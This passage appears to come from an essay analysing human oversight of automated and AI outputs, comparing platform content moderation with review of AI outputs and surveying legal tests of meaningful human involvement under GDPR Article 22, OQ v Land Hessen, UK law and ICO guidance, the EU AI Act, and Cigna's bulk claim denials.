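Overall rates can also hide neglect of small languages. Euronews (2024) reported that in early 2024 TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. If one in 1,000 harmful posts is in Estonian, missing every Estonian one would raise a platform's overall miss rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Meta says its new AI covers languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, but coverage doesn't guarantee good moderation. The EU requires platforms to report accuracy for each of its 24 official languages, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram did so.

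Human review has also harmed the reviewers. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, published by APC, which campaigns on internet rights, describes moderation as relying on underpaid workers and "outsourced trauma". Sparing people this work is a good reason to automate it, though the posts that still reach reviewers may be more disturbing on average. Checking translated letters is unlikely to traumatise anyone, but an AI provider's staff could face much the same strain as moderators if they read only conversations that software flags for violence or abuse.

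### Where posts and AI outputs differ

Anyone who sees a public post can report it, but often only the requester sees an AI output. User reports still catch videos that TikTok's software has not dealt with in time. TikTok removes 99.5% of offending videos before any user reports them, but the other 0.5% came to nearly a million videos in the second quarter of 2026. When Facebook began publishing its hate speech figures, users were finding most of what it removed. AI providers would have to start without that help where requesters can't recognise mistakes. A clerk who knows no Portuguese won't report a bad translation, and nobody reports a wrong label that goes straight from one program to another.

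Appeals also depend on visibility. A user whose video disappears can see that it is gone and object. A customer who complains about a smoking heater and gets an apology for late delivery may not know that a model labelled the complaint. Outsiders such as Science Feedback can check platforms' claims because posts are public, but they can sample private AI conversations only if the AI company or its customers provide them.

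Privacy also makes sampling less efficient. Suppose a platform has a billion views a day and one dangerous post accounts for a million of them. A random sample of 10,000 views will include that post about ten times. If each AI output has one reader, a single dangerous output among a billion has only a one in 100,000 chance of appearing in a sample that size. Platforms can also concentrate review on the few posts that reach huge audiences, but audience size can't guide the review of outputs that each have one reader.

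Sampled AI outputs are also harder to judge than sampled posts. A moderator can usually compare a post with a written rule, but the clinic's bilingual nurse needs five minutes and the English original to check one letter.

AI providers have an advantage over content platforms when a fault repeats, because they can correct it in the model itself. A platform can't retrain all the millions of people who write posts to stop breaking its rules.

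But a repeated fault can also do a lot of damage before anyone reacts. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of posts Meta wrongly removed. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026) reports one employee's warning about this risk. Meta could at least restore wrongly removed posts.

Late review prevents much less harm from AI outputs than from social media videos. TikTok took more than a day to remove about 7% of the videos it took down in the second quarter of 2026, nearly 14 million in all. If a harmful video would have had a million views and a moderator removes it after 300,000, the removal still prevents the other 700,000. But if an AI mistranslates the instructions for a blood thinner and a patient follows them, deleting the translation afterward doesn't protect that patient.

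Until then, the clinic could still telephone the patient. That is more like a product recall than moderation, because somebody has to trace where the output went and reach the person before they use it. An AI provider that finds a faulty translation in its sample may know only which account sent the request, and the clinic may be the only one with the patient's number.

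## What the law accepts as human involvement

If a patient bleeds heavily during an operation because of a mistranslated letter, a court may ask whether the clinic took proper care. The laws that deal most directly with human involvement are narrower and cover decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or a benefit. A translation isn't a decision about anyone, so these laws would probably not apply to the clinic's letters even if nobody read them. But in applying these laws, regulators and judges have had to spell out what a person must do before a decision counts as human.

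### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

In 1978 France barred its courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed a person's behaviour. A European directive generalised the idea in 1995, as Rijo recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). Since 2018 the rule has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law.

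Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

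Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a decision is still "solely" automated if an employee rubber-stamps the system's score. Human involvement has to be meaningful rather than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under this rule. Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers gave them poor ratings, which cut off their income from the platform. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the events date from 2018 to 2022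 and Uber has appealed.

Uber says its policies include human reviews, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also denies ever having automated permanent deactivations, according to the part of the story that Euronext carries. The dispute is therefore about whether people reviewed the decisions. Somebody at Uber must have set up the software, but the regulators evidently did not count that as human intervention.

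### The credit score that decided the loan

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, a credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others with similar characteristics. OQ asked for the data behind the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

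The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that software had produced the score, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision, and Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies.

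The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain how it had calculated the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it generally wouldn't know.

The Court relied on how often a low score led to a refusal, not on how carefully a bank employee had looked at OQ's file. That rate, like the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, is weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed the cases. But the Court was asking what decided the outcome. Low scores led to refusal in almost all cases, which is good evidence that the score decided it, whether or not the banks were wise to follow the score.

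The ruling applies most naturally to companies that sell their own scores. If a bank sent applicants' details to a language model and followed its answers, the model's provider would often be processing the data on the bank's instructions. In that case, the bank would be the obvious party to hold responsible for the decision.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) when it left the EU, and its version is known as the UK GDPR. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

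The Act clarifies the test and reduces the consequences of failing it. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", so a lot depends on how the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, interprets it. Under the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person should review the decision before it takes effect, while they can still change it. The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the data behind the decision, and have the authority to alter the result.

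The ICO also lists several kinds of involvement that are not enough. Designing or building the system doesn't count, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. Putting in the data and leaving the system to decide doesn't count either. The ICO comes close to directly rejecting the view that starting a request is a form of control, because it excludes both the engineer who sets up an overnight job and the clerk who only pastes in a file.

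Ad hoc spot checks also fail the ICO's test, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. An employer that reads 5% of its automated rejections may learn a lot about its software, but the other 95% are still solely automated.

In *Meaningful human involvement*, which covers recruitment software, the ICO found that many employers were making solely automated decisions without realising it. Most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. In one case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a manager clicked on each one. The successful candidates in the same process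 may have received a careful human decision.

This guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming in mid-November. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the final version will inform a statutory code of practice. A court could also read the Act less strictly than the ICO does, particularly on whether every decision needs its own review.

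### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems themselves, whether or not they make decisions about people. Its rule on human oversight, Article 14, covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. These are either stand-alone systems for purposes the Act lists, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, or AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

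Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
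- stop the system safely.

The list resembles the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, especially knowledge and the power to intervene. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to read every output. Oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a person who monitors the whole stream of outputs and can halt it might be enough. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities. This stricter rule would be largely unnecessary if Article 14 required human review of every output.

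The AI Act's mention of automation bias is unusual in a law, and may not achieve much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also examine how hard it would be to enforce a duty to make people aware of it. A provider could put a warning in the manual and claim to have complied. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which suggests that such a warning would change little.

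None of these duties applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for the listed purposes on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the resulting amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027, and VdA, a Portuguese law firm, gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance harder than lawmakers had expected.

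Most everyday chatbot requests will remain outside Article 14 after those dates, because asking for a recipe, an article summary or advice about a rash is not a listed purpose. Article 22 seldom applies to these requests either, because they don't produce a decision about a person. Since both laws regulate only certain uses, the clinic's translation software is probably outside both, although a wrong translation could do more harm than many of the decisions they cover.

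### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known case of bulk approval comes from American health insurance, where the legal question was different. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system called PxDx at the insurer Cigna. The software flagged claims for tests and treatments that Cigna didn't consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that handling 50 at a time took about ten seconds.

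At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. In that time, the doctors could have carefully reviewed only a few difficult cases. Spending five minutes on each of 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total, would have left no time for the rest.

Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said that PxDx sped up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures, and that nobody went without care because the review took place after treatment. It also said that the software simply matched codes and did not use AI. The point about care is fair, but a patient whose claim Cigna rejected could still receive the bill. Whether the software used AI matters less than it seems, because the doctors' part would have been the same if a language model had flagged the claims.

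Patients in California sued Cigna in July 2023, arguing that it had let a computer make judgments it had promised a doctor would make. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let other claims continue. The insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and the judge did not accept Cigna's reading that this allowed an algorithm to decide. At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' account was true, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors had worked.

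### One employer, three ways to use a model

Suppose the online marketplace advertises warehouse jobs and uses a language model to assess applications. A manager might paste one application into a chat window, ask whether to interview the person and read the answer. The marketplace might instead have software score 1,000 applications overnight and send rejections to the 600 lowest-scoring applicants before anyone arrives at work. Or the software might hold the 600 rejections until a manager selects them all and clicks "confirm".

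| Test | One typed prompt, answer read | Overnight batch, nobody reads | Batch confirmed in bulk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Human decision if the manager weighs the application too | Solely automated, so it needs an exception | Solely automated, despite the click |
| *OQ v Land Hessen*, if an outside firm sells the scores | The firm may be deciding if the manager nearly always follows its score | The firm is probably deciding too | The firm is probably deciding too |
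| UK GDPR | Same test as Article 22 | Usually lawful with safeguards | Usually lawful with safeguards |
| AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 | Covers a hiring tool, but a general chat service is less clear | Someone must be able to monitor and stop the system | The same, and a click doesn't prove that anyone can |

Even when a manager types the prompt, reading the answer is not quite enough. If the manager reads the model's three fluent reasons for rejecting an applicant but never opens the application, they have reviewed only the model's explanation. The ICO would expect the manager to consider the facts behind the recommendation.

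Under the UK rules, the marketplace can either involve a person meaningfully in all 1,000 decisions in the batch or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. At five minutes per application, the first option would take about 83 hours a night. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens during the decision, from human intervention, in which a person reviews the decision afterwards on request. If 30 rejected applicants asked for a review, the reviews would take two and a half hours. This takes less time and is more honest than bulk confirmation, but it protects only the applicants who know about the decision and think it worth contesting.

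In the bulk case, a hiring tool might well meet Article 14's design requirements if it lets the manager open every application, explains the scores and has a working "stop" button, even if the manager never uses any of these features. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A regulator would find it harder to establish whether a particular manager then exercises judgment, and might need timing records like those in the Cigna case.

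The Cigna lawsuit adds a test that depends on what an organisation has promised. If the marketplace tells applicants that a person considers every application, the overnight batch breaks that promise. Bulk confirmation arguably does too. The record of a manager's click might help an applicant prove it, because it would show 600 rejections in the same second.

### Where starting a request has legal weight

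Starting a request matters a great deal for legal responsibility. Under the GDPR, the main duties fall on whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and the marketplace decides both when it schedules the nightly job. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports that the ICO has warned companies that they remain responsible for protecting personal data even when AI acts autonomously. The duty generally falls on the organisation rather than on the employee who typed the prompt or wrote the schedule.

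But the same act doesn't show that a person made the decision. The marketplace is answerable for all 1,000 applications because it chose to run the software on them, but that choice didn't involve a person in deciding any of them.

An earlier human choice can count as the decision itself when it leaves the software nothing to judge. The ICO gives the example of a business that decides which payment cards to accept and has a machine apply the rule. Similarly, if the marketplace rejects everyone without a driving licence for a driving job, people made that decision when they set the requirement. But if it tells a language model to reject anyone who seems unreliable, the model has to judge each applicant, and the rejection could count as a human decision only if a person considered the application first.
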